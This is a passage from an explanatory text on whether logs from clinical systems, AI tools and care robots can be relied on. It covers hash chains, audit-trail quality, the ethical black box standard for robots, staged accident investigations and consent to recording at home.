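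If only the robot's own alarms can stop the overwriting, the buffer would lose the clip behind an ordinary "dose taken" entry. Noori and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in choosing records by risk. People therefore need a way to stop the overwriting too, such as a button on the robot and a command that the agency can send when a client doesn't answer the phone. The buffer must also keep its contents if the battery runs out, since a loss of power may be part of the incident.

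Even a well-designed buffer keeps clips only from evenings when something went wrong. If the released clip shows a raised glass, the manufacturer learns that a raised glass can fool the detector, but not how often it does. To estimate how often, the manufacturer needs randomly chosen clips from ordinary evenings, taken from clients who have agreed to this use.

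## Whether a record can be relied on

Suppose the care agency has kept everything from the evening before the woman's fall, including the camera clip, the scores and the settings. It still has to decide how far to believe these records. A record can be sound in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to check five properties separately:

- *Attribution*: the entry names the person or program that acted.
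- *Completeness*: every event that should have produced an entry did so.
- *Accuracy when written*: the entry was true when the system wrote it.
- *Integrity*: nobody has changed, removed or inserted anything since.
- *Correct time*: the timestamp matches the moment of the event.

The robot's "dose taken" entry fails only on accuracy. It identifies the right program, its timestamp is correct, and nobody has altered it, so an inspector who checked only for tampering would pass it.

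### How each property fails in care

Shared logins are a common threat to attribution. If a nurse logs on to a ward computer at seven and a colleague uses the same session at eleven to record an insulin dose, the log will attribute the entry to the nurse. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes a study of two small Swedish hospitals, where the patient registration system stayed logged on for all staff to use and someone had written a password on the wall of a consultation room.

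Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed medical staff in Israel online for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. Of the 299 who answered, 220 had been given a colleague's password, including all 45 residents. Around 2,500 people had seen the invitation, and those who had shared passwords may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody else among the 2,500 had ever been given a colleague's password, the share would still be about 9 percent. Most interns explained that they needed the system for their work and had no account of their own. Interviews may understate the practice. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened.

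A network outage can leave a gap in a log. If a ward loses its connection from 02:00 to 02:40, the pumps keep running and the nurses keep working, but the central log receives nothing, and someone reading it the next day sees forty minutes without activity. Devices can store their entries and send them later. If they can't, the log should at least mark the gap. *Analysing multi-perspective patient-related data during laparoscopic gynaecology procedures* used the anaesthesia machine's timestamps to find missing samples and inserted blanks in their place. Gaps can also occur because staff lack access to the system. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found that temporary staff sometimes can't record the care they give because they don't have access to electronic systems.

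A record can be wrong because the sensor was wrong. A pulse oximeter on a cold finger may read 82 percent oxygen saturation when the true figure is 96. The log records the 82 it received, and an AI model that receives the same reading may raise an alarm. Nothing in the log distinguishes this from a real emergency, so an investigator needs a second source, such as a blood test from the same hour.

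A late edit can damage a record's integrity. Suppose a doctor writes "no chest pain" at 16:00, the patient has a heart attack at 22:00, and the doctor changes the note to "mild chest discomfort, advised to return" at 23:00. The edit may be an honest correction or a cover-up. If the system keeps both versions with their times, a reader can at least ask the doctor about the change, which is one reason lawyers request edit histories. If the system overwrites the old text, the new version appears to have been written at 16:00.

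An unsynchronised clock can reverse the recorded order of events. If a monitor records that a patient's heart stopped at 14:07 and a defibrillator records the first shock at 14:05, staff appear to have shocked a patient whose heart was still beating. If a third unsynchronised clock timestamped the AI alarm, reviewers can't tell from these times whether the alarm came before the heart stopped.

*Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on hospital clocks. One researcher examined more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals and found wrong times throughout. Another team compared a video camera with a medical record server and found their clocks drifted apart by about half a second an hour, which would reach six minutes in a month if nobody reset them. A wearable sensor sold as taking 256 readings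 a second actually took 255.69, so software that keeps time by counting those readings would fall behind by about 105 seconds a day.

Synchronising every device to one time server removes most of this error. Goodwin and colleagues' intensive care database in Toronto also records the time of each measurement from at least two clocks, which shows when the clocks disagree.

### How good hospital audit logs are

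Hospitals have kept access logs for far longer than AI event records, but access logs can still be incomplete. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* (Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues, 2013) examined seven audit trails from four Portuguese hospitals. Only three had fields for all four essentials: the user, the date and time, the patient, and the information viewed. In five of the seven, at most 40 percent of the data was complete. Only one trail was detailed enough to check for contradictions, and 1.6 percent of its sessions appeared to include activity after the user had logged out.

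None of the seven systems marked whether a time was in summer time. When the clocks go back in autumn, one hour occurs twice, so an entry at 01:50 may come before or after one at 01:10. None of the systems could record who had opened the audit trail.

The hospitals ran about 21 information systems each, but the IT managers interviewed could each name only one with an audit trail. At one hospital, IT staff had switched off the laboratory system's trail. Cruz-Correia and colleagues attributed the trails' poor quality mainly to hospitals not asking suppliers for proper ones, and saw no great technical obstacle. The data date from 2011 and 2012 and come from hospitals that agreed to take part, so they can't show how common these faults are today, but the faults are a useful list of things to check.

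Evidence on timing is more favourable. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared times derived from audit logs with times recorded by observers during 101 clinic visits. The average differences were small, but they varied between visits, with a standard deviation at least twice the average difference for every event compared. Some of that variation may be observer error. Such logs are suitable for estimating how long visits usually take, but less suitable for establishing what happened in a single visit, which is what an investigator usually needs.

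Conclusions drawn from a log also depend on how its measures are defined. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found 102 studies based on such logs, 40 of which used measures calculated by the software vendor. The review's published correction, *Correction to* (2022), explains how the vendor Cerner defines active use: more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement in a minute, or logged events less than 45 seconds apart. A hospital that used active time to check whether doctors review AI output could therefore miss a doctor who read an AI-drafted summary for two minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard, and count a doctor who clicked away five alerts in a row as reviewing.

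### AI tools that share one account

AI tools create a new version of the shared login. A *service account* is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads charts through a service account, and a receptionist asks it why her neighbour is in hospital. The access log shows that the assistant opened the neighbour's chart at 14:02, as it does with thousands of other charts every day. Access logs are meant to catch this kind of snooping, but the receptionist's name isn't in the log, so a privacy officer who searches for it will find nothing.

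*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if the assistant uses the user's own login, no later log can distinguish the program's actions from the person's. If a doctor asks one question and the assistant opens forty charts to answer it, the log will show that the doctor opened all forty.

US health privacy rules require a unique identifier for each user. Kiteworks' *AI Agents, HIPAA, and the PHI Access Problem* warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, often run on shared accounts that cannot show which agent opened a record or who authorised it. Kiteworks is a vendor in this market, so its claim that this happens often needs independent support, but it is clear how sharing an account would hide this information.

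The usual remedy is a credential that names both the person and the program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends this kind of *delegated* access instead of letting programs impersonate their users. According to *AI Identity* (2026), each grant of access should trace back to a person or organisation with legal standing, and each step should narrow what the next program may do. If the assistant gives a second program a task that requires only one patient's blood results, that program should be allowed to read those results and nothing else.

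*Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* proposes that hospitals testing AI agents log each time an agent accesses a clinical record, including the purpose, the agent's identity and the person or organisation responsible. MedLog's minimum requirement, the identity of the calling program, would not be enough for this, because a log could meet it by naming only a service account.

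One question can also expose many patients. If the receptionist asks who came in last night, the answer may list thirty people. Moehrke (2019), in *AuditEvent for Patient*, a discussion among developers of health data standards, argues that the server should wait for the results, then write one entry for each patient listed. If it wrote only a single entry for the search, none of the thirty could later find out that someone had seen their name.

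Recording who asked a chatbot a question can be simple. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's medical centre where staff sign in individually and the centre stores the conversations and access records itself. Attribution is harder when several programs pass work to each other. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) studied a clinical research system with several AI agents and found a log that looked sound but recorded the wrong agent.

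### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A good tool for protecting integrity is the *hash function*, which turns any data into a short *fingerprint* (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always produce the same fingerprint, but changing even one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data that match a given fingerprint.

In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each fingerprint, *h*, from the new entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

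*h*(n) = H(entry n, *h*(n − 1))

Here are three entries from the robot's log, with shortened, invented fingerprints:

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lid opened, 20:03:10 | (start) | 7c1e |
| 2. "Dose taken", 20:03:53 | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3. Nurse finds both tablets, 09:40 | b904 | 2fa8 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "dose not taken". Its fingerprint becomes, say, 51d3, but entry 3 still contains b904, so the two no longer match. Correcting entry 3 would change its fingerprint and break the link to entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. According to *AuditWeave* (2026), the same check exposes inserted, deleted or reordered entries, and it needs only a single file and a checking program. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version that reports the position of the first mismatch.

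A chain alone doesn't protect against the organisation that keeps it, which could change an entry and then recalculate every fingerprint. The organisation should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone independent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a related point about a cloud company's log service, whose guarantee fails if the company is a party to the dispute. The robot's manufacturer would be in that position if it kept the only log and the daughter blamed the robot. If the manufacturer had sent the agency the latest fingerprint every midnight, the agency could have detected any change made to that evening's entries after midnight.

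Checking a chain becomes laborious as the log grows. Proving that one patient's record belongs to the New York log of 2.9 million appointment records could mean working through most of the others. A *Merkle tree* shortens the proof by combining fingerprints in pairs. With eight entries, A to H, it works like this:

1. Calculate a fingerprint for each entry.
2. Join neighbouring fingerprints and calculate one for each pair: AB, CD, EF and GH.
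3. Do the same with the pairs, to get ABCD and EFGH.
4. Join those two to get a single fingerprint for the whole log, the *root*.

To prove that C is in the log, the hospital supplies three fingerprints: D, AB and EFGH. The checker combines C with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH to get the root. If the result matches the root the hospital lodged earlier, C was in the log at that time. The checker never sees the other seven entries, which matters when they concern other patients.

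Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. Twenty-two doublings cover 4,194,304 records, which is enough for New York, so a proof for one New York record needs at most 22 fingerprints, or 704 bytes. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) reports measurements that fit this rule, with 10 fingerprints for 1,000 events and 16 for 50,000.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with applying these trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009. *PDFS* (2018) explains that their design also allows a short proof that today's log only adds entries to last week's. An auditor who kept last week's root can use this proof to confirm that nobody has rewritten the older entries.

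### What the fingerprints leave open

These methods establish that an entry has not changed since someone lodged the root, but not that the entry was true. The manufacturer could prove that "dose taken" belongs to the log even if the tablets were still in the box. A chain also fixes the order in which the software wrote its entries, but the clock that timestamped them may have been wrong throughout. If nurses share a login, the chain preserves the name on the account, even when a different nurse made the entry.

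*Right to History* (2026) numbers its log entries consecutively, so a deleted entry would show up as a missing number, but an event that the software never logged would leave no gap. A hash chain over the Vietnamese tetanus log would have passed every check, even though the log left out all the lower-risk predictions.

Finding such omissions requires a count from outside the log. A hospital that pays for each model call could compare the provider's bill with its own event records. If the bill lists 10,000 calls and the log has 9,400, then 600 are missing from the log, even if all the fingerprints match.

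The faults that Cruz-Correia and colleagues found were mostly blank fields and ambiguous times, which a hash chain would have preserved. A hospital with similar logs should first give each staff member and program a separate login, fill in the essential fields and synchronise its clocks. Hashes are easy enough to add afterwards, and they are most useful when the log's contents could damage the organisation that keeps it.

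### ALCOA and Part 11

Drug regulators have long faced this problem, because they judge a medicine partly from records kept by the company that wants to sell it. They expect those records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which they abbreviate as *ALCOA*. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

The principles predate generative AI, but they can be applied to an *ambient scribe*, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it:

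| Principle | Usual meaning | For an AI-drafted note |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who made it | Name the model version and the doctor who signed |
| Legible | People can read and understand it later | Store readable text, and explain any score or code |
| Contemporaneous | Someone recorded it at the time | Save the draft when the model produces it |
| Original | It is the first record or a true copy | Keep the draft as it was before the doctor's edits |
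| Accurate | It is correct | Check the note against what the patient said |

Accuracy needs the most care, because a log can accurately record an output that is itself false. If a patient mentions chest pain and the AI scribe writes "denies chest pain", a log containing those words is an accurate record of the output, but the note is wrong. An auditor who compares only the log with the note will find that they agree. To find the error, the auditor has to check the note against the recording of the consultation, which is arguably the original record. If the hospital deletes the recording after a few days, the scribe's draft becomes the earliest remaining evidence, and nobody can check it against what was said.

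Records must be contemporaneous, so an explanation the model gives a week later can't be filed as its reason for what it wrote. Reasoning text saved at the time meets this requirement, though it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Some vendors return encrypted reasoning, which is also contemporaneous but isn't legible to a hospital that can't decrypt it.

The US rule 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997, turns several of these principles into legal requirements. It covers electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as those from drug trials and manufacturing, but generally not ordinary hospital charts. Companies must validate their systems, which means showing that they work reliably as intended. They must keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete records, and a change must not hide what was there before. Each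 electronic signature must belong to one person and show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship.

Part 11 describes its audit trail as a record of an operator's entries and actions. This description fits a researcher correcting an AI draft better than the model that wrote the draft, so a trail designed only around human users could start with the correction and omit the draft. A model also cannot sign for its output, because the rule defines a signature as an individual's. A person has to sign instead, and the signature's stated meaning should make clear whether that person wrote or reviewed the text.

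Validation is difficult when the same input can produce different outputs. *ClinAgent*, an AI tool for processing trial data, separates the language model from fixed rules that always give the same result, and logs every tool call. Its design assumes that a human takes part in any decision that affects safety. Its developers do not claim that it complies with Part 11 or with Annex 11, the European equivalent. They leave that judgement to each organisation that adopts it, because compliance depends on how the organisation uses the tool and controls its records and signatures.

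A valid signature also doesn't show how carefully the signer read the text. A trial doctor could sign forty AI-drafted entries in ten minutes, each with the correct name, time and meaning. The timestamps would at least show that the doctor spent an average of fifteen seconds on each entry.

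## What a care robot should record

A robot that moves around a home, fetches drinks and answers questions can go wrong in many more ways than a tablet sensor, which needs to log only a few numbers. The robot's manufacturer has to choose what to record before anyone knows which of these failures will matter. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. Later versions of their ethical black box also store the software's commands to the motors and the decisions behind them, so that investigators can reconstruct accidents and near misses.

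*The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, from the Responsible Technology Institute, calls it irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one that interacts with people) without a recorder. The word "ethical" in the name refers to the people who deploy the robot.

### The argument for a recorder

Set out step by step, the case is this:

1. Robots that work among people will have accidents.
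2. Somebody has to find out how and why each accident happened, to prevent another and to establish who was responsible.
3. Without a record of what the robot detected, decided and did, this is close to impossible.
4. A recorder that runs continuously supplies that record.
5. It is therefore irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one.

Hardly anyone counts robot accidents, so the claim that they will happen in care settings is a forecast. For *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues searched the US workplace safety regulator's records for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. They knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the press reported it. Their reasons for expecting more accidents are plausible. Factory robots usually work inside cages and have trained operators, while a care robot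 works next to untrained and often frail people, in rooms that weren't set up for it.

The third step is too strong as a general claim, because the operator's memory was enough to explain the Therac-25's fault in Tyler. It is much closer to the truth for someone who lives alone and may remember nothing.

A recorder may also explain less than its advocates hope, because many robots now rely on models that learned from examples rather than on written rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part of the software that reasons about ethics, and says investigators will discover from them exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is reasonable if the software follows written rules.

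Winfield and Jirotka also argue that robots are unlikely to win public trust without this kind of transparency, but the evidence for that is thinner. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, cite a survey about a driverless car that hits a girl when nobody else is there. 73 percent of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such a collision. People evidently want a record of what a car did on a public road, but they may feel differently about a recorder in their bedroom.

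### The 2022 draft standard

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard, numbered 0.1, that anyone may use without paying. It defines three types of record:

| Record | Number | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of a responsible person; recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
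| Data data | One | Number of robot data records; position of the next one; date and time of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Time on the robot's own clock | Motor commands and actual positions; battery level; sensor readings; sound; camera stills; text commands and replies; decisions and reasons; Wi-Fi status; manufacturer's own fields |

Every record also contains its size, a date, a time to the millisecond from the recorder's clock, and a checksum (a short code for detecting damaged data). A robot data record has times from two clocks, so an investigator can see when they disagree.

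Recording motor commands separately from actual positions helps investigators tell mechanical faults from software faults, which was difficult with the Therac-25. If the software commanded an arm to rise 30 degrees and it rose 5, something blocked the arm or the motor failed. If the software commanded only 5 degrees when the arm should have risen 30, the fault lies in the software or its sensor data.

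The robot logs a decision as a four-digit code and, if the manufacturer chooses, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot logs decision 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" and turns left. Two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05, so a reader can check the stated reason against the readings in the same record.

The suggested default is to record motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, a camera still every ten seconds, and commands and replies as they occur. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The researchers would also like robots to use the recorder's data to answer "Why did you just do that?", which they acknowledge would break the one-way rule. When the storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest.

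The draft standard makes almost everything about the robot's behaviour optional. A robot data record containing only a date, two times and a checksum would comply. Some freedom is sensible because a robot without a microphone cannot record sound. But a care agency that reads in a brochure that a robot complies with the draft standard learns how the manufacturer formats its data and almost nothing about which data it keeps.

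The draft also has no dedicated field for the robot's position, which Winfield and Winkle's team had wanted to record, or for the version of an AI model. Both would have to go into the manufacturer's own fields. The draft sets no minimum storage period and includes no way to stop the overwriting after an accident. Its checksum is non-cryptographic, so it does not protect against deliberate changes. The draft specifies a 64-bit checksum but provides only eight hexadecimal characters, enough for 32 bits. Winfield (2022) describes the draft, *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, as incomplete and asks for corrections.

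### Eleven seconds of the woman's evening

The example below shows how this format might record the moments around the robot's false entry. It uses invented values and omits the dates, sizes, checksums and the robot's own clock.

| Recorder time | Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20:03:44:000 | actV 001:+0102.50; actV 002:+0098.00; batL 058; wifi 1:71 | Angles of the two wheels; battery level; connected to Wi-Fi |
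| 20:03:45:000 | camF 01:00307200: (image) | Still from camera 1 |
| 20:03:46:000 | actV 001:+0102.50; actV 002:+0098.00; batL 058; wifi 1:71 | Same wheel angles, so the robot is standing still |
| 20:03:48 to 20:03:52 | Three more records with the same values | Still standing |
| 20:03:53:200 | decC 0031:score 0.83, threshold 0.80; sysX 01:detector 4.2, configuration 17 | Decision 31, with a reason; software version in a manufacturer's field |
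| 20:03:54:000 | actV 001:+0102.50; actV 002:+0098.00; batL 058; wifi 1:71 | Still standing |
| 20:03:55:000 | camF 01:00307200: (image) | Next still |

If the woman raised her hand to her mouth between 20:03:47 and 20:03:50, neither still shows it. A robot that takes a picture every ten seconds has only a 30 percent chance of capturing a three-second movement. The manufacturer should have the robot take pictures more often for a short time after the lid opens.

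The draft leaves the list of decision codes to the manufacturer or operator, so a reader without that list can't tell what decision 31 was. A manufacturer could also leave the reason blank, and the agency would then have a correctly formatted entry, "decC 0031", with no score or threshold.

The event record described earlier has more detail about the detector's decision, including the evidence that she was holding a tablet. The recorder also logs the hours before and after the decision, including the battery level, which might explain why no call went out.

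The robot has to keep those entries until someone can read them. At the default rates, the recorder writes six records every ten seconds, so one with room for 400, as in the draft's example, would fill up in about 11 minutes. To keep the entry from 20:03 until the nurse counted the tablets at 09:40, the robot needs room for about 29,400 records. Stills of the size in the draft would take up about 3 gigabytes, partly because the format stores images as text, which doubles their size.

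### The mock accidents

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project led by Jirotka, tested the recorder by staging accidents. In the first scenario, which bidt later retold, an elderly woman lies on the floor while her robot wanders about and fails to call for help. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to hire an actor as the resident and recruit a neighbour with no background in robotics and a health professional as the paramedic.

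In the more modest pilot, in April 2022, five men from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, and the resident "Rose" became "Ross". Only the man who played Ross knew the whole scenario. The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid with a touchscreen on its chest. Two colleagues from Oxford, who knew nothing about the circumstances, inspected the scene and the robot, read the recorder's data and interviewed all five men. Winfield reports that although the testimony was not always reliable, the two correctly worked out the robot's role and recommended changes to how the complex operated. He withheld the details so the team could reuse the scenario.

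The full version took place that July, with five volunteers and two new investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety. According to RoboTIPS, they also worked out the robot's role correctly. The project promised a full report in an open-access journal, but its list of publications, *publications and useful links*, has no paper devoted to that investigation, so there is no public account of what the investigators could and could not establish from the log in the care-robot cases.

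*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes an accident staged in February 2024. Paul, a warehouse worker who wears powered supports on his arms, argues with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Later Paul goes back to lifting boxes alone, and one falls on his face. The recorder stored 12 values a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

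Mike told the investigators that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account. But because of a fault that day, the recorder had received no data from the wearer's muscle sensors, so the investigators could not rule out a push. They were much surer why the box fell. Every value in the log had dropped to zero at that moment, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, and the organisers had indeed cut it.

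All those zeros could also have come from a faulty recorder. The investigators therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. They had trouble interpreting the data without an expert on exoskeletons. They also regretted interviewing the witnesses before reading the log, because they would have asked better questions after reading it.

These exercises show that outsiders can use such a log and reach the right answer. They do not measure how much the log helped, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. That comparison would be easy to add. The organisers also programmed Pepper with fixed behaviour for the July accident, so the investigators never had to explain a decision a robot had learned to make.

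### Why investigators need witnesses

The World Economic Forum (2022) calls the recorder a "built-in witness". The comparison is useful as long as investigators remember how little the recorder can observe. *Robot Accident Investigation* works through an imagined inquiry into Rose's fall. The recorder's data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, and that its own sensors produced errors. The log does not record a fall. The cleaner says she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which is the likely reason for the errors. Rose says she had climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard. The robot could not have recorded either fact as a cause.

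The imagined team uses a method called *why-because analysis*:

1. Collect the testimony, the recorder's data and the physical evidence.
2. Establish the facts, checking testimony against other evidence where possible.
3. List what happened, along with what should have happened and did not.
4. Work back from the accident. For each factor, ask whether the accident would still have happened without it.
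5. Draw the factors that pass this test as a graph, with the accident at the top.

Rose's case needs two graphs, one for her fall and one for the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall. The team first recommends a backup connection through the mobile phone network. The robot had asked Rose aloud for help with its connection, but she probably did not understand the problem, so the team also recommends that the robot alert an engineer.

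The test in step 4 can miss a fault when several safeguards fail together. Working sensors alone would not have produced a call for Rose, because the connection had also failed. A reviewer who applied the test mechanically would therefore rule out the damaged sensors as a cause, even though they still needed repair.

In the running case, the test identifies the lowered threshold as a cause of the robot's failure to ask the woman about her tablets. The test is much harder to apply to her fall, because someone would need to know whether she would still have fallen if she had taken them. No robot log can settle that, though her doctor might have a view, or she might remember tripping over a rug.

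Witness accounts have weaknesses too. Accident investigators told RoboTIPS that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for example as shy. If a neighbour says the robot ignored the woman, an investigator should ask what the neighbour saw it do. It may have moved away from her, or stood still while she called. The log may then show whether its microphone picked anything up.

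People can also give a robot's evidence too much weight, especially if the robot explains itself aloud in fluent sentences. Salvini and colleagues advise against basing an investigation on robot evidence alone. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues had already written in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that nobody should take a robot's own account at face value.

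### A flight recorder without air accident investigators

Aircraft recorders are useful partly because of the institutions around them. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915, decades before the recorder, and international conventions govern the work of the agencies that followed. A modern aircraft records more than 1,000 kinds of data, typically for 17 to 25 hours, and trained people can read them. An aircraft recorder also stops after a crash, whereas a care robot may keep working beside an injured person and overwrite the evidence.

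No dedicated agency investigates accidents with robots at home. For care homes in England, Winfield and colleagues suggest reporting accidents to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care, and to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces. They doubt that either has the expertise to investigate robots, and they want both to set up specialist branches. Until then, they write, in many cases people can only contact the manufacturer. Their ideal investigation team has an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and one of the manufacturer's engineers.

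No country could send five people to investigate every time a robot wrongly records "dose taken". The same paper reports that the English health service records over 2 million safety incidents a year, and that hospitals and airlines investigate most of their own incidents, often within days. For care robots, it would be more realistic for the agency to investigate ordinary incidents with help from an independent engineer, and for a national body to investigate serious ones and look for patterns across manufacturers. The agency can do this only if it can open the log without the manufacturer's permission. Otherwise, the family still depends on the manufacturer's goodwill, even though the robot has a recorder.

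### Decisions that no written rule explains

The draft's decision field suits a robot that follows rules, because "obstacle detected, turn left" is a complete explanation if the software contains that rule. A neural network that scores a camera image at 0.83 has no comparable rule to record, and giving "tablet swallowed" as the reason would only restate its conclusion.

The researchers first proposed that manufacturers should design AI software to be transparent and traceable. This mostly restates the problem for neural networks, whose decisions are hard to trace. Salvini and colleagues later accepted that an explanation produced after the event may not match the actual decision, and they argue that investigators should always be able to extract the raw data.

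That is the better answer, because an engineer with the raw data can rerun the detector and test what affected its score. But the draft does not require a record of the images, lid times, model version or settings needed for a rerun. If the robot continues to learn in the woman's home, the manufacturer must also keep a copy of the model as it was that evening.

### Consent in somebody's home

The pilots whom a flight recorder records are at work, in a cockpit, for a few hours. The woman is at home all day. Recording less is the simplest protection, and the draft's optional fields allow it. One reasonable set of defaults for her robot would be:

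| Data | Question it may answer | What it reveals | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, battery, connection | Was the robot working? | Very little | Always record |
| Lid times, scores, threshold, software version | Why did it enter "dose taken"? | When she opens the box | Always record |
| Robot's movements and position | Did it hit her, or go to her? | Which rooms she uses | Keep for a few days |
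| Pictures around each dose | Was it a glass or a tablet? | Her kitchen and anyone in it | Only with consent; delete after 72 hours |
| Sound | Did she call for help? | Every conversation | Off, except after a suspected fall |

With sound off by default, an investigator could not tell whether the person in the robot's care called out before the robot suspected a fall. That person might accept the gap if somebody explained it, or might prefer to have the microphone on.

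Dementia makes her choice harder to establish. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision until someone establishes otherwise, and it treats each decision separately. A person who can retain the relevant information only for a short time may still be able to decide. The woman might be able to choose whether she wants a camera in her kitchen, even if she could not follow a contract about data sharing. Showing her the robot's picture of her own table would help her decide more than a form would.

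A person who has agreed to be recorded may later forget that the camera is there. Her signature from March is weak evidence that she accepts a recording in November, so staff should ask again from time to time. The robot should also have a visible light and a cover for its lens. If she hangs a tea towel over the camera, staff should treat that as a refusal, at least until somebody has talked to her about it.

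If she cannot make the decision even with help, her daughter can make it for her only with legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney. Whoever decides must act in the woman's best interests, take account of what she used to want, and consider whether something less intrusive would do. Neither the agency's wish for evidence in case of a complaint nor the daughter's wish for reassurance is enough by itself to justify recording.

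A person with dementia may be unable to tell anyone what happened to her, which is a strong argument for recording her care. She stands to gain more than most from a good record, but her consent to it is the least certain. The best time to ask is early in the illness, while she can still say which recordings she would accept later.

Visitors to the person receiving care have not agreed to be recorded. A notice by the door tells them about the camera, and a button could pause pictures and sound during a visit while the battery and movement records continue. The log should mark the pause so that nobody later mistakes it for a fault. Processing pictures on the device keeps them off the company's servers, but the camera still films the visitors.

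The home is a workplace for care workers, and those who might lose shifts by refusing to be recorded cannot freely consent. Limits on how recordings are used protect them better than a signed consent form does. *Robot Accident Investigation* explains that airlines commonly keep information their safety teams collect out of disciplinary proceedings so that staff will report problems openly. A care agency could similarly promise to open recordings only after an incident, and never to use them to check how long a worker stayed.

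That promise cannot be absolute. If the agency opens a clip to check a tablet and sees a worker hitting the woman, it has to act, and it should have told its staff in advance that it would. Salvini and colleagues raise the harder question of whether robots should report harm themselves, even when this compromises privacy, but they leave it open.

### What has become of the proposal

The RoboTIPS team originally wanted the recorder to be compulsory. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* proposes that the law require a recorder in all robots and some AI systems. The team presented the draft standard to a group of British parliamentarians, and Winfield promised further versions, but the project's publication list includes none after 2022. The team built recorders for Pepper, two small research robots and the exoskeleton. The project's news up to March 2025 doesn't mention any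 care robot on sale with a recorder.

IEEE, the international engineering association, published standard 7001-2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems, with Winfield as its first-named author. It defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so a buyer can ask for a particular level and check whether the robot reaches it. The standard is voluntary, and it covers all kinds of autonomous systems, so it does not replace a detailed list of what a care robot should store.

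Humanoid robots are spreading mainly outside care. *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) puts worldwide installations at about 16,000 in 2025, driven largely by China and early use in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry. This figure is a poor guide to robot use in care homes, where a robot may be a tabletop companion or a wheeled trolley rather than a humanoid.

A care agency buying robots now can write its logging requirements into the purchase contract. It should ask for a heartbeat signal, the list of decision codes, a button that stops the robot from overwriting its log, and software that lets the agency's own staff read the log. Before signing, the agency could stage a false "dose taken" entry in an empty flat and check whether someone who wasn't there can work out from the log what happened.

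## What to monitor once a care system is in use

A purchase contract can secure a good log, but the log improves care only if someone reads it and acts on it. Logging is recording events, and monitoring is checking those records for signs of trouble. In *auditing*, someone who does not run the system periodically judges it against criteria set in advance. An auditor might count the tablets in fifty homes once a year, then ask whether the agency's own checks of "dose taken" entries would have caught a faulty detector.

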